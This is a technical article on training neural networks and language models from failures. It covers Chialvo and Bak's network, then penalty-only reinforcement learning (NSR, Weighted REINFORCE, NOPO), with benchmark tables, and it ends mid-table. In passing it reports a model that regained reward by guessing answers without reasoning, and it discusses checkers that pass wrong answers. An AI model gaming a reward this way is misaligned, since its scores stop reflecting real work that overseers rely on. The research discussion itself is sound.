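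Chialvo and Bak's first argument for learning from mistakes is that learning stops as soon as the answer is right, so no connection becomes so strong that the network can't easily abandon it. Their second argument is that an agent in a new situation makes more mistakes than right choices, so it has more opportunities to learn from mistakes. This argument is based only on the number of opportunities, but a rare success can teach far more than a common failure.

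### Relearning and the parity problem

In Chialvo and Bak's simulations, a network with 7 inputs, 300 middle neurons and 7 outputs learned to connect each input to its assigned output within a few hundred steps. When the assignments changed, it learned the new ones quickly too. It relearned the original assignments much faster than it had first learned them.

In a later paper, *Adaptive learning by extremal dynamics and negative feedback*, Bak and Chialvo say that the basic rule leaves no such memory. The size of the penalties may explain the difference. In the earlier simulation, each mistake lowered a connection by 0.01, so old connections stayed close to the strongest ones. The later paper used penalties of up to 1, the full initial range of connection strengths.

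To preserve old solutions, Bak and Chialvo changed the rule so that a connection that has ever contributed to a right output receives a much smaller penalty. In one simulation, such connections lost 0.001 per mistake, while others lost a random amount between 0 and 1. The network had 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 200 randomly connected neurons between them. Bak and Chialvo repeatedly changed the right output for one input. The network took hundreds or thousands of steps to learn at first, but after several changes it typically adapted within 10 steps.

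This speed comes from returning to connections that worked before, which would not help if the right answer were always new. The rule also no longer depends on failures alone, because past successes affect how severe a later penalty is. The benefit fades over time because most connections will eventually have succeeded at least once.

The smaller penalties also allow the network to learn sequences. In one run, it had to produce four outputs in order, and any error penalized the whole sequence. Training included shorter sequences taken from the end of the full one. The network learned the last step after 4 attempts, the last two after 35, the last three after 57 and all four after 67. Without the smaller penalties, errors in the early steps would have destroyed the connections for the later ones.

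A harder test is the *parity problem*, in which the network receives a string of zeros and ones and must output whether the number of ones is odd or even. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so the network can't treat the digits separately. The two-digit case, known as exclusive-or (XOR), is a traditional test for neural networks. Networks with enough middle neurons solved it after a few tens of examples.

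With 3,000 middle neurons, the network also learned to solve the problem for strings of up to six digits. The learning time grew roughly as *I*^1.4, where *I* is the number of possible strings. Each added digit doubles *I* and so multiplies the learning time by about 2.6, which means six digits take about 49 times as long as two. The network trained on every possible string, so the result shows that it can store the right answers but doesn't test whether it can work out answers for strings it hasn't seen.

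*Beyond Hebb* (Klemm, Bornholdt and Schuster, 2000) presents a rival version that also learns XOR and is more robust to noise. According to Bak and Chialvo, this version penalizes a connection only after it has made a small number of mistakes. Bak and Chialvo considered this unnecessarily complicated, but it has the same advantage as waiting for several failures before excluding an action.

*Learning by mistakes in memristor networks* (Carbajal, Martin and Chialvo, 2022) adapted the method to simulated *memristors*, electronic components whose resistance changes under a high enough voltage and then stays at its new value. A mistake triggers a voltage that raises the resistance along the path the signal took. After a small network had learned its task, the researchers repeatedly raised the resistance of a random 10% of its memristors by 5%. Each time, the network returned to zero errors within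 a few more steps.

### Interference and random search

Penalizing one mistake can also undo a correct answer. If two inputs send their signals through the same middle neuron but need different outputs, at least one of them gets the wrong output. Correcting that mistake weakens the connection from the shared neuron, so the other input may lose its correct answer.

Wakeling, in *Order-disorder transition in the Chialvo-Bak 'minibrain' controlled by network geometry*, found that this interference sets a fairly sharp lower limit on the size of the middle layer. Learning is almost impossible if the layer has fewer neurons than the number of inputs multiplied by the number of outputs, so a network with 8 inputs and 8 outputs needs at least 64 middle neurons. Well above the limit, few paths overlap, and the number of mistakes needed stays close to its minimum. The method therefore needs a much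 larger network to remain flexible. Penalty-only training of language models carries the same risk of interference, because many different answers depend on the same weights.

In *Adaptivity and 'Per learning'*, Wakeling (2004) then tested whether the network would adapt better if it also strengthened successful connections. The network had 10 inputs and 10 outputs. In one task, a random input was given a new correct output each time the network had learned the current set of input-output pairs. When rewards were more than a tenth as large as penalties, the number of mistakes the network made before adapting grew exponentially with successive changes. Smaller rewards prevented this exponential growth, but the network still did worse than with penalties alone. It matched the penalty-only version only when no connection could become stronger than the maximum strength at the start.

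These results support ignoring successes when the right answer keeps changing and the checker is accurate. Wakeling also found that penalizing connections less if they had once succeeded helped greatly when the task alternated between two fixed sets of answers, but made no significant difference when one answer at a time changed at random.

The network changes nothing after a pass, so if an unreliable checker always accepts a wrong output, the network will keep producing it. If someone later repairs the checker, the network can abandon that output quickly, because it never strengthened the connections behind it. But with the smaller penalties for connections that were once successful, the wrong output would be more likely to return, since the checker's earlier passes would count as successes.

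Cosma Shalizi criticised an early version of the model in *Notes on a Talk Entitled "Is the Brain Critical?"* (1997), after hearing Bak present it. That version also strengthened connections after successes, so not every criticism applies to the penalty-only rule. Shalizi pointed out that the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby had already built a machine, the homeostat, that learned with even less information. It received only negative feedback, and responded by discarding all its connections and starting again at random.

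Shalizi also objected that the model reacts to failure by trying things at random and forgetting part of what it knew. A cyclist who sees broken glass ahead swerves around it without pedalling at random or forgetting how to pedal. The smaller penalties partly address the forgetting, and the four-step task shows that the later model could learn at least simple sequences. But the objection to random search still applies to new problems. Bak and Chialvo acknowledge that the basic network takes about as long to find each right connection as a random search would, because a penalty rules out the current path without indicating which other path to try.

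## Training language models only on their wrong answers

Unlike the basic Chialvo–Bak network, a language model starts with much higher probabilities for some continuations than for others. Penalising one continuation shifts probability mostly to the others that were already likely. If these are good, penalties alone can make the model more accurate.

### Splitting the objective in two

In Zhu and colleagues' version of RLVR, the reward *r* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives the answer *y*, training minimises the following loss, averaged over all questions:

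loss = −(sum over all answers of *r* × π(*y*))

Because *r* has only two values, the loss is the sum of two parts:

- PSR loss = −(total probability of the right answers)
- NSR loss = total probability of the wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues had to turn off the usual subtraction of the average reward to train on one part alone. Every remaining reward in an NSR run is −1, so subtracting the average would make them all zero and leave the model nothing to learn from.

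### What one penalty does to the next token

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token *v* a score *z*ᵥ and turns the scores into probabilities:

πᵥ = exp(*z*ᵥ) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens)

Suppose the model writes token A in an answer that turns out to be wrong. NSR then changes the scores to make A less likely. Raising A's own score would increase its probability at the rate π_A × (1 − π_A), while raising the score of another token *v* would reduce it at the rate π_A × πᵥ. To lower A's probability, the training program therefore makes these changes, multiplied by the learning rate:

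- A's score changes by −π_A × (1 − π_A).
- The score of every other token changes by +π_A × πᵥ.

The next table shows this calculation for four tokens. Its last column uses a learning rate of 1, far higher than in real training, to make the effect visible.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (penalised) | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.505 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.18 | 0.384 |
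| C | 0.08 | +0.048 | 0.090 |
| D | 0.02 | +0.012 | 0.022 |

B gains about 88% of the probability that A loses. The odds between B and C also rise, from 3.75 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1, whereas an exclusion list would have left them unchanged. NSR therefore favours the alternatives the model already preferred. This helps if B is right but does little if D is right, because D's probability barely rises.

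PSR reverses the sign of every update. If A had appeared in a right answer, its probability would have risen to 0.69 and B's would have fallen to 0.23, even if B also led to a right answer. *Entropy* measures, in bits, how evenly the model spreads its probability. In this example it starts at 1.37. The penalty raises it to 1.46, and the reward would lower it to 1.23.

Developers often add an *entropy bonus* to the training objective to keep a model's answers varied. In the example, this bonus would lower A by 0.26 and raise C by 0.13, but B by only 0.08. Zhu and colleagues consider it a poor substitute for NSR because it flattens the distribution regardless of which alternatives are plausible.

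According to the paper, the formula also protects tokens the model is nearly certain about. NSR penalises every token in a wrong answer, including correct grammar and correct early steps, but if the model gave such a token a probability of 0.99, its score falls by only about 0.01. Once the model stops getting a question wrong, NSR makes no further changes on that question, whereas PSR keeps reinforcing answers the model has already mastered.

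However, the formula assumes the program can change each score separately. In a real model the scores depend on shared weights, so penalizing a wrong answer can also affect right answers that resemble it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found this in GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. On some questions, the penalties made the probability of right answers rise less or even fall, but on others it rose more with the penalties than without them.

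### Why rewards and penalties give different results

The probabilities of right and wrong answers to a question add up to 1, so lowering the total probability of the wrong answers raises that of the right ones by the same amount. With unlimited samples and very small steps, PSR and NSR would therefore change the model in the same way.

The four-token example shows this if B is the only right token. The loss used in training divides a token's probability by its probability when the model wrote it, so penalizing A raises B by 0.18/0.60 = 0.30, and penalizing C or D raises B by the same amount. The model writes a wrong token 70% of the time, so NSR raises B by 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 on average. PSR acts only on the 30% of samples that contain B but raises B by 0.70 each time, which also averages 0.21.

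In practice, the program samples a few answers per question and makes several updates from them. PSR makes the right answers in the sample more likely and every other answer less likely, including right ones that were not sampled. The model therefore tends to repeat the same answers, much as the reward-inaction scheme can end up always choosing one action. NSR makes the wrong answers in the sample less likely, which leaves more probability for right answers that the model has yet to write.

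The balance changes when right answers are rare. If B had a probability of 0.01, PSR would apply to one sample in a hundred but would raise B by 0.99. NSR would apply to the other 99 and raise B by 0.01 each time, while moving most of the probability from one wrong token to another.

### Results on mathematics problems

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems. Each batch contained 1,024 problems, and each model wrote eight answers to every problem. PSR and NSR trained on only part of each batch, while PPO and GRPO, the two standard algorithms in the comparison, trained on all of it.

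The researchers tested the models on the MATH test set and on two American mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is right. Drawing only *k* answers would give a noisy estimate, so they drew *n* = 256 from the 7B model, counted the *c* right ones and calculated

Pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* are wrong. For example, if one of four answers is right, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

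The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 | AMC23, Pass@1 | AMC23, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
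| NSR | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Although NSR trained only on wrong answers, it scored within about two points of the best method on every test with one attempt per problem. With 256 attempts, it scored higher than PPO, GRPO and PSR on all three tests. PSR had the best single-attempt scores on both competition tests, but on MATH it already scored lower than the untrained model at four attempts (81.6% against 83.7%).

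The differences at 256 attempts are small. The model trained with NSR solved 16 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, and the untrained model solved 14. On the other two tests, the NSR model only matched the untrained one. The main benefit of NSR was that the model found right answers in fewer attempts and could still solve problems it had previously solved only occasionally.

Entropy on held-out problems stayed close to its original level under NSR and fell quickly under PSR, with PPO and GRPO in between. PSR also produced the largest share of training problems on which all eight answers were right, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting to the right answers the model had already found.

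The problems in this study have known answers, so the checker was reliable. The experiment therefore shows what penalties alone can do, but it doesn't test unreliable rewards. PSR reduced variety here even though the passes were accurate, so false passes aren't the only cause. With a one-sided checker, the case for which Xu and colleagues designed their method, PSR would also train the model on many wrong answers labelled as right.

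### Evidence that the ability was already there

Qwen3-4B provides a clearer test of where the improvement comes from. It has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, that can be turned off. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this mode off, so they knew the model had abilities it wasn't using.

| Qwen3-4B on MATH | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode, no further training | 94.5 | 97.8 |
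| Non-thinking mode after NSR | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| Non-thinking mode after GRPO | 93.9 | 98.2 |

NSR and GRPO both brought the non-thinking mode up to the level of the thinking mode. PSR did not improve it and made Pass@k clearly worse on MATH and AMC23. According to Zhu and colleagues, PSR strengthened the model's dominant way of answering and so suppressed a better one, while NSR weakened the dominant way whenever it failed, which allowed the better one to emerge.

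### Keeping a small reward for right answers

Zhu and colleagues saw NSR's performance decline noticeably after hundreds of updates, so its tendency to preserve what the model knows isn't enough to keep longer training runs stable.

Their solution is to keep a small amount of PSR:

loss = λ × PSR loss + NSR loss

With λ = 1, this is REINFORCE, an early and simple reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.1, which gave a right answer a tenth of the weight of a wrong one, and called the result Weighted REINFORCE. It did not show the same decline in long runs. It matched PPO's single-attempt score on MATH and had the highest score on AIME 2025 for every number of attempts except one. It clearly lost to NSR only on AMC23 at 256 attempts, by a single problem.

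With a reliable checker, even a small weight on successes is useful. Ignoring successes entirely makes an agent somewhat less stable, so it makes sense only if the passes are so unreliable that learning from them would do more harm than the lost stability.

### When the model has few good alternatives

If NSR works by moving probability to good answers the model already considers likely, it should fail on problems where the model has no such answers. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and several kinds of logic puzzle. They measured the models' initial ability by Pass@k. Each run lasted 300 steps, and the baseline was DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Egashira and colleagues also used. SynLogic and KOR-Bench in the table are collections of logic tasks.

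| Model and test | Untrained | DAPO, both kinds of answer | NSR | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama, KOR-Bench operations | 60.4 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 |

NSR achieved more than 90% of DAPO's improvement in mathematics, where Qwen was strong. It produced no improvement on the puzzles that both models almost always got wrong, while PSR produced large gains from a few right answers. NSR slowed the loss of entropy on the puzzles too, but greater variety didn't help when nearly all the answers were wrong.

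The pattern has exceptions. Wu and colleagues consider Llama weak in mathematics, but NSR raised its MATH500 score by 4.4 points and did slightly better than PSR. NSR also brought no gain on KOR-Bench's counterfactual questions, although Llama was already strong there, scoring 86.4%.

The mathematics results may also have arisen because Qwen's training data included the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 21.2% of cases, and Llama did so in 3.8%. If a model had memorised the correct answer, NSR could make that answer more likely by penalising wrong ones. Wu and colleagues think prior ability matters more than memorisation, because NSR and similar methods also helped on KOR-Bench operations, where neither model could complete any question exactly.

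### Runs in which penalties alone failed

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the result even for mathematics. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for 300 steps.

| Model | Only right answers | Only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improves, but less than with both | Improves, but less than with both |
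| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Drops sharply, then recovers by guessing answers without reasoning | Fluctuates and eventually writes garbled text |

Zhu and colleagues reported better results with NSR than with GRPO at high *k* on the first of these models. On the same model, Tang and colleagues found that NSR only matched DAPO at Pass@32. They attribute the garbled text to the same redistribution of probability that helps elsewhere. Each penalty moves some probability away from likely tokens, and after enough penalties, irrelevant tokens become too probable.

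The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues divided each batch into 16 updates and Zhu and colleagues into 4, so Tang's model received far more updates over 300 steps. Zhu and colleagues had themselves reported that NSR declines in long runs. The two studies also used different training problems and standards of comparison.

The two groups agree on other points. In Tang and colleagues' runs on the distilled DeepSeek model, penalties kept entropy high and led to longer answers, while rewards did the opposite. Training only on wrong answers (NSR) also did better on new problems than training only on right answers (PSR), even though it earned less reward in training. However, penalizing tokens that were already unlikely reduced entropy, because most of the probability taken from them went to the dominant token.

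Both groups also favour giving wrong answers more weight than right ones. Tang and colleagues tried different relative weights when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best. They didn't try Zhu and colleagues' ratio of a tenth in that comparison, but they did test Weighted REINFORCE. Averaged over five tests of mathematics, science and programming, Weighted REINFORCE scored slightly higher than DAPO on all three models (37.4 against 36.3, 45.3 against 44.1 and 60.9 against 60.1).

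The paper's own method, A3PO, did better still, at 40.4, 48.7 and 63.4. It gives extra weight to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in right answers. The extra weight shrinks as training continues, because keeping it for too long made performance collapse.

All the penalty-only runs described so far used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The nearest evidence on larger models comes from *Aletheia* (2026), which trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to check code. It compared GRPO, which learns from both right and wrong answers, with RAFT, which learns only from right ones. GRPO's advantage in ranking programs correctly, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, grew from 7.2 points in the smallest model to 10.8 in the largest. Its advantage in picking the best of several programs stayed at about 12.6 points at every size. Larger models therefore still benefit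 from wrong answers in addition to right ones, but the comparison did not test whether they can learn from wrong answers alone.

### Questions the model always gets wrong

When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO gives all of them a score of zero. According to *NGRPO* (2025), DAPO discards these groups, along with those in which every answer is right. This wastes a lot of computation on hard problems. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong 43% of the time.

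In Zhu and colleagues' version of NSR, every wrong answer earns −1 regardless of the others, so the model can learn even from groups with no right answer. But Wu and colleagues describe their NSR runs as DAPO runs that ignore right answers. If they kept DAPO's group scoring, their models learned nothing from groups without a right answer, which must have been very common on SynLogic. With a success rate of 1.5% on each puzzle, about 89% of groups of eight would contain no right answer. Wu and colleagues' results may therefore underestimate what Zhu and colleagues' version could do on such tasks, although the model would still have had few good alternatives to favour.

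*Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) adds a penalty to GRPO for groups in which every answer is wrong. The size of the penalty depends on the model's confidence in each wrong answer, and a single setting balances the influence of these groups against groups with mixed results. The method improved every Pass@k score for both Llama and Qwen models. GRPO still rewarded right answers in the mixed groups, so the result supports learning from more of the failures, but not from failures alone.

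The method also relies heavily on the checker being accurate. A model may never solve a problem because it is too hard, or because a faulty test rejects every right answer. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many such tests among the problems its model failed most often. On these problems, the extra penalty can train the model to avoid right answers, while GRPO without it would learn nothing.

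### Which wrong answers are worth using

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, argue that a model learns most from mistakes that look convincing. They trained a separate model to produce such mistakes, using GRPO with a reversed reward. The reward was highest for a wrong answer with orderly, persuasive reasoning, lower for a right answer, and −1 for breaking the required format. Without the format penalty, the model could have produced wrong answers by leaving out the final answer.

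They then used *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers were the target model's own right answers, so this training doesn't rely on penalties alone. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks for models that had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning.

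| Model | No further training | Ordinary wrong answers as rejected | Convincing wrong answers as rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

(The published averages divide the sum of the seven scores by eight, so the true averages are higher, but their order is the same.)

Training on convincing mistakes worked better than training on ordinary ones in all three models, but it added at most about half a point to the scores reinforcement learning had already achieved. The abstract reports a 2.03% improvement over models trained with reinforcement learning, but that number matches the 7B model's lead over a different method, which scored 37.86.

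One of their control experiments shows that false rejections can make a model worse. They removed the requirement that the rejected answers be wrong, so that some could be right, and trained the original 7B model on the resulting pairs. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 33.28 to 26.99. When they trained the same model with the requirement in place, the average rose from 33.28 to 34.53.

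In *Learning from Mistakes: Negative Reasoning Samples Enhance Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate wrong answers, which makes such answers more likely rather than less. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to mathematics problems, then trained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on either its right solutions or its wrong ones.

| Model | Mathematics, right solutions | Mathematics, wrong solutions | General reasoning, right solutions | General reasoning, wrong solutions |
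|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.60 | 37.20 | 41.50 | 52.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.51 | 53.48 | 51.44 | 66.19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.01 | 74.08 | 71.31 | 81.17 |

Right and wrong solutions were about equally useful in mathematics, but the wrong ones led to much better results on general reasoning. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the many valid steps that a solution with a wrong final answer often contains, and to the greater variety of wrong solutions, which makes the model less likely to overfit to one style. The benefit was much smaller when they trained on general knowledge questions and tested on mathematics, and in that setting right solutions were slightly better for a 14-billion-parameter model.

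Di and colleagues tried the same approach, which scored 37.86 in the 7B model, on their three models after reinforcement learning. The average score fell for all three, though two improved on ARC, a set of science questions outside the training subject.

Some of these solutions may also have been right. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors in 3,660 of the rejected mathematics solutions. It attributed 2,599 of them (71%) to faults in the evaluation, a category that covers errors in the answer key and failures to read the model's answer correctly. If these labels are accurate, many of the models in the "wrong solutions" group were largely imitating right answers, and an NSR run on the same data would have penalised those answers.

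## Penalty-only training when a checker can reject but not confirm

Xu and colleagues designed *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* (NOPO) to train language models with one-sided checkers. NOPO penalises answers that the checker rejects and treats those that pass as unlabelled, so they earn no reward.

A penalty makes one answer less likely, but it doesn't determine which answers should become more likely instead. Suppose a model writes 16 programs for a hard problem and all of them fail. Penalising them shifts probability to the model's other likely programs, which will probably fail too. The next update penalises those, and after many updates the model may have moved far from its original behaviour without writing a correct program. NOPO limits this drift by weakening the penalty on answers that have already become unlikely and ignoring groups in which every answer failed.

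### A penalty that fades

The fading penalty comes from research on *unlearning*, which means making a model forget particular training data, such as private details or copyrighted text. The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, reverses the usual training update to lower the logarithm of the text's probability. This logarithm has no lower limit, so the updates stay just as strong after the model has forgotten the text. In *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a model trained this way quickly lost its general abilities and wrote gibberish.

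Zhang and colleagues took the DPO loss and left out the preferred answer. Let *R* be the probability of the rejected answer divided by its probability under the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss for that answer is

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + *R*^β)

and its effect on the model is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

*W* = 2*R*^β / (1 + *R*^β)

At the start *R* is 1, so *W* is also 1. As the answer becomes less likely than under the reference model, *W* falls towards zero and the penalty fades. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so halving an answer's probability lowers *W* only to 0.97. But small changes add up over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 2% less likely, *R* falls to about 0.000000002 and *W* to 0.23.

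This slows the collapse but doesn't rule it out. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights move away from their original values in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under their loss. They also tested unlearning on a language model that had learned the biographies of 200 fictional authors. When it had to forget 10% of them, only the new loss combined with ordinary training on the other biographies achieved meaningful forgetting while preserving most of the model's usefulness. A checker that can only reject can't supply trustworthy positive examples like those biographies.

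### Weighting each group by its passes

The unlearning experiments used a fixed set of unwanted texts. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new failures, so Xu and colleagues added a weight for each group of answers to the same question:

weight = (number of passes / group size)^γ

γ is normally 1, so a group of 16 answers with 4 passes has a weight of 4/16 = 0.25. Each of the 12 failures receives a quarter of the usual penalty. The loss is an average over all 16 answers, so the total penalty is 12 × 0.25 / 16 ≈ 0.19. In a group with no passes, the weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the 16 failures. The table compares these totals at the start of training, when *W* is 1.

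| Passes out of 16 | Weight | Total penalty with NOPO | Total penalty without the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weight makes NOPO learn most from problems where about half of the answers pass. Without it, the largest penalties would come from the problems the model is furthest from solving. The weight also protects the model from a faulty test that rejects every right answer to a problem, because NOPO skips problems where no answer passes. However, it also skips many hard problems with sound tests. If each answer has a 2% chance of passing, 72% of groups of 16 answers will contain no pass.

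NOPO doesn't learn strictly from failures alone, because it also uses the number of passes. A pass earns no reward, but it strengthens the penalties on the failed answers in its group. Suppose the four passes in the example are all wrong answers. If the checker had rejected them, NOPO would have ignored the group. Instead, it penalises the other 12 answers, and some of the probability they lose goes to the four false passes.

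The weight also makes NOPO with γ = 1 the same, at the start of training, as Dr. GRPO without its rewards for passes. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it gives each failure in this group a score of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

### Results with sixteen attempts

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, for up to 150 steps. They took rewards only from each benchmark's one-sided checker and used the full test suites and answer keys only to measure true accuracy. They compared NOPO with GRPO, Weighted REINFORCE (which gives passes a tenth of the weight of failures), and EM-RL (which ignores the checker and trains the model to be more confident).

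The table shows Pass@16 in percent, with the 4B model first in each cell and the 8B model second.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Weighted REINFORCE | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 13.6 / 16.1 | 15.9 / 17.0 | 18.6 / 18.5 | 19.5 / 20.0 |
| CodeContests | 41.2 / 43.1 | 43.8 / 49.6 | 47.6 / 50.4 | 50.5 / 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.4 / 34.9 | 36.2 / 37.1 | 38.5 / 41.1 | 39.6 / 42.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 71.3 / 56.3 | 74.4 / 60.6 | 75.0 / 59.4 | 79.4 / 66.3 |
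| OlympiadBench | 73.8 / 74.4 | 74.4 / 77.0 | 73.7 / 74.7 | 75.3 / 76.5 |
| Average | 46.9 / 44.9 | 48.9 / 48.3 | 50.7 / 48.8 | 52.9 / 52.1 |

NOPO had the best score in nine of the ten comparisons. EM-RL barely improved on the untrained models, averaging 47.2 and 44.9.

GRPO did slightly better than NOPO only on OlympiadBench with the 8B model. The 8B model caught only 8.8% of its own wrong answers there, so NOPO had few failures to learn from. The 4B model caught 12.5%, and NOPO led GRPO by 0.9 points. In the other eight comparisons, the checker caught at least a third of the wrong answers, and NOPO led by 3.0 to 6.7 points. A one-sided checker therefore has to catch enough wrong answers, and its rejections have to be accurate.

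The results don't clearly show that false rewards were the main reason for GRPO's lower scores. If they were, NOPO's lead should be largest where the highest share of passes is wrong. For the 4B model, NOPO led by 6.7 points on CodeContests, where about a fifth of passes were wrong, but by only 3.6 on TACO, where almost two-thirds were. As a percentage of GRPO's score, the lead was larger on TACO (23% against 15%), but it was only 7% on ZebraLogic, where 73% of passes were wrong.

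Part of NOPO's advantage may therefore come from keeping the model's answers varied, a benefit that Zhu and colleagues also found with a reliable checker. Training GRPO with the full test suites would help separate the two explanations, but Xu and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

### One attempt or many

NOPO's advantage depends heavily on the number of attempts. The next table shows the percentage of problems the 4B model solved in *k* attempts.

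| Benchmark and training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, untrained | 25.0 | 33.5 | 41.2 | 47.4 | 51.1 |
| CodeContests, GRPO | 37.2 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 45.9 | 48.5 |
| CodeContests, Weighted REINFORCE | 22.4 | 37.0 | 47.6 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| CodeContests, NOPO | 26.9 | 40.6 | 50.5 | 57.9 | 67.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, untrained | 26.0 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 42.3 |
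| LiveCodeBench, GRPO | 29.4 | 33.1 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, Weighted REINFORCE | 26.2 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 42.6 | 48.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, NOPO | 25.3 | 33.7 | 39.6 | 44.9 | 50.9 |

GRPO was clearly better at a single attempt. On CodeContests, it raised accuracy from 25.0% to 37.2%, while NOPO reached 26.9%. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO did slightly worse than the untrained model. The two methods were about equal at four attempts, and NOPO was better with more than four. At 512 attempts, GRPO solved fewer problems than the untrained model on both benchmarks.

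Rewarding passes therefore worked well for a user who takes the first answer, even though many of the programs that passed were wrong. This fits Rad and colleagues' theory, because the public tests on CodeContests accept every correct program but only about 9% of the wrong ones.

NOPO suits an agent that can make many attempts and recognise a correct one. The public tests can filter out many wrong programs, but after NOPO training on CodeContests, 16.6% of the programs that passed them were still wrong.

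Xu and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved in 512 attempts. Of the 239 CodeContests problems, the untrained model solved 122. The model trained with NOPO solved 120 of these and 40 others. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 73 of the untrained model's 74 and 16 others. The researchers take this as evidence that NOPO extends what the model can do, instead of only making its existing solutions more likely. But if the untrained model writes a particular program once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 60% chance that it won't write it in 512, so some of the new solutions may have been possible but rare before training.

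### Problems outside the training set

These experiments trained and evaluated the models on the same problems. The models had no access to the hidden tests, but each CodeContests problem could appear about ten times during training. The scores therefore measure how much a model improves on its training problems when trained with a weak checker.

The transfer experiments are better evidence of general improvement. Xu and colleagues trained the 4B model on one collection of programming problems and tested it on three others, including CodeForces, which they never used for training. The table shows the average Pass@16 on the three unseen collections.

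| Training problems | Untrained | GRPO | EM-RL | Weighted REINFORCE | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 29.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.9 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 31.9 |

GRPO's improvement at 16 attempts did not transfer to new problems, while NOPO improved on every unseen collection. In another run, training on TACO raised NOPO's score on CodeContests to 51.1%, slightly higher than its score after training on CodeContests. This makes it unlikely that NOPO's gains came mainly from memorising solutions. However, the transfer results don't include single attempts, where GRPO had its advantage on the training problems.

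### What each part contributes

Xu and colleagues trained the 4B model on TACO with several versions of the method and with plain NSR.

| Version | TACO | Average on three unseen collections |
|---|---|---|
| NSR | 18.4 | 38.7 |
| Fading penalty, no group weight | 17.8 | 38.5 |
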